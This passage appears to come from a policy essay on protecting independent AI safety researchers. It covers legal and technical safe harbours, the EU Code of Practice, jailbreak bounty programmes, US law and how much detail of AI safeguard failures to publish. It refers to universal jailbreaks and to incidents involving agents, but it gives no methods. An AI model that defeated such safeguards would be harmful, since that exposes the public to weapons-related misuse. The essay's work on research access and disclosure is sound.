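The open letter of March 2024 asked AI companies for a safe harbour for independent research. In a paper that month, Shayne Longpre and colleagues set out the proposal in two parts. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or giving them a fair appeal.

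The EU's Code of Practice has since adopted much of this. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to models on the market and not to take legal or technical action against them in retaliation for their tests or publications. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. This is a substantial gain, but it covers only evaluators who meet the company's published criteria, not everyone with an account.

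Companies have also expanded their rewards for people who find flaws. Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Such programmes help companies find flaws to fix, but they don't give researchers a right to tell the public if the company does nothing.

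American lawmakers have done less. A 2022 Justice Department policy directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main hacking law, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts, and a test for discrimination may not count as security research. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to support exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the main obstacle to that research was companies' control over their own platforms. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees but not outside researchers. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025, Broadband Breakfast reports.

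### How much to publish

Publishing a fault lets other developers check for it, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. It can also give attackers a method, expose a victim's systems or reveal trade secrets. These dangers need different treatment. In ordinary software, researchers often wait until the maker has repaired a flaw before they publish the details. Waiting works for a fault in a sandbox, but instructions that help someone make a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed its model.

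A regulator should receive the complete record, but only people with clearance should see weapons information. The public should learn what the model did, who was affected, which type of safeguard failed and whether someone independent has checked the repair. When a company removes something for commercial reasons, the report should state the reason, so that readers don't assume the material was too dangerous to publish. OpenAI, for example, cited its intellectual property when it limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning.

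Speed and accuracy can also conflict. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. A law could require a short factual report within days and an explanation later. Anthropic's July report gave other companies an early warning even though part of its explanation was wrong, and the company corrected it when it knew more.
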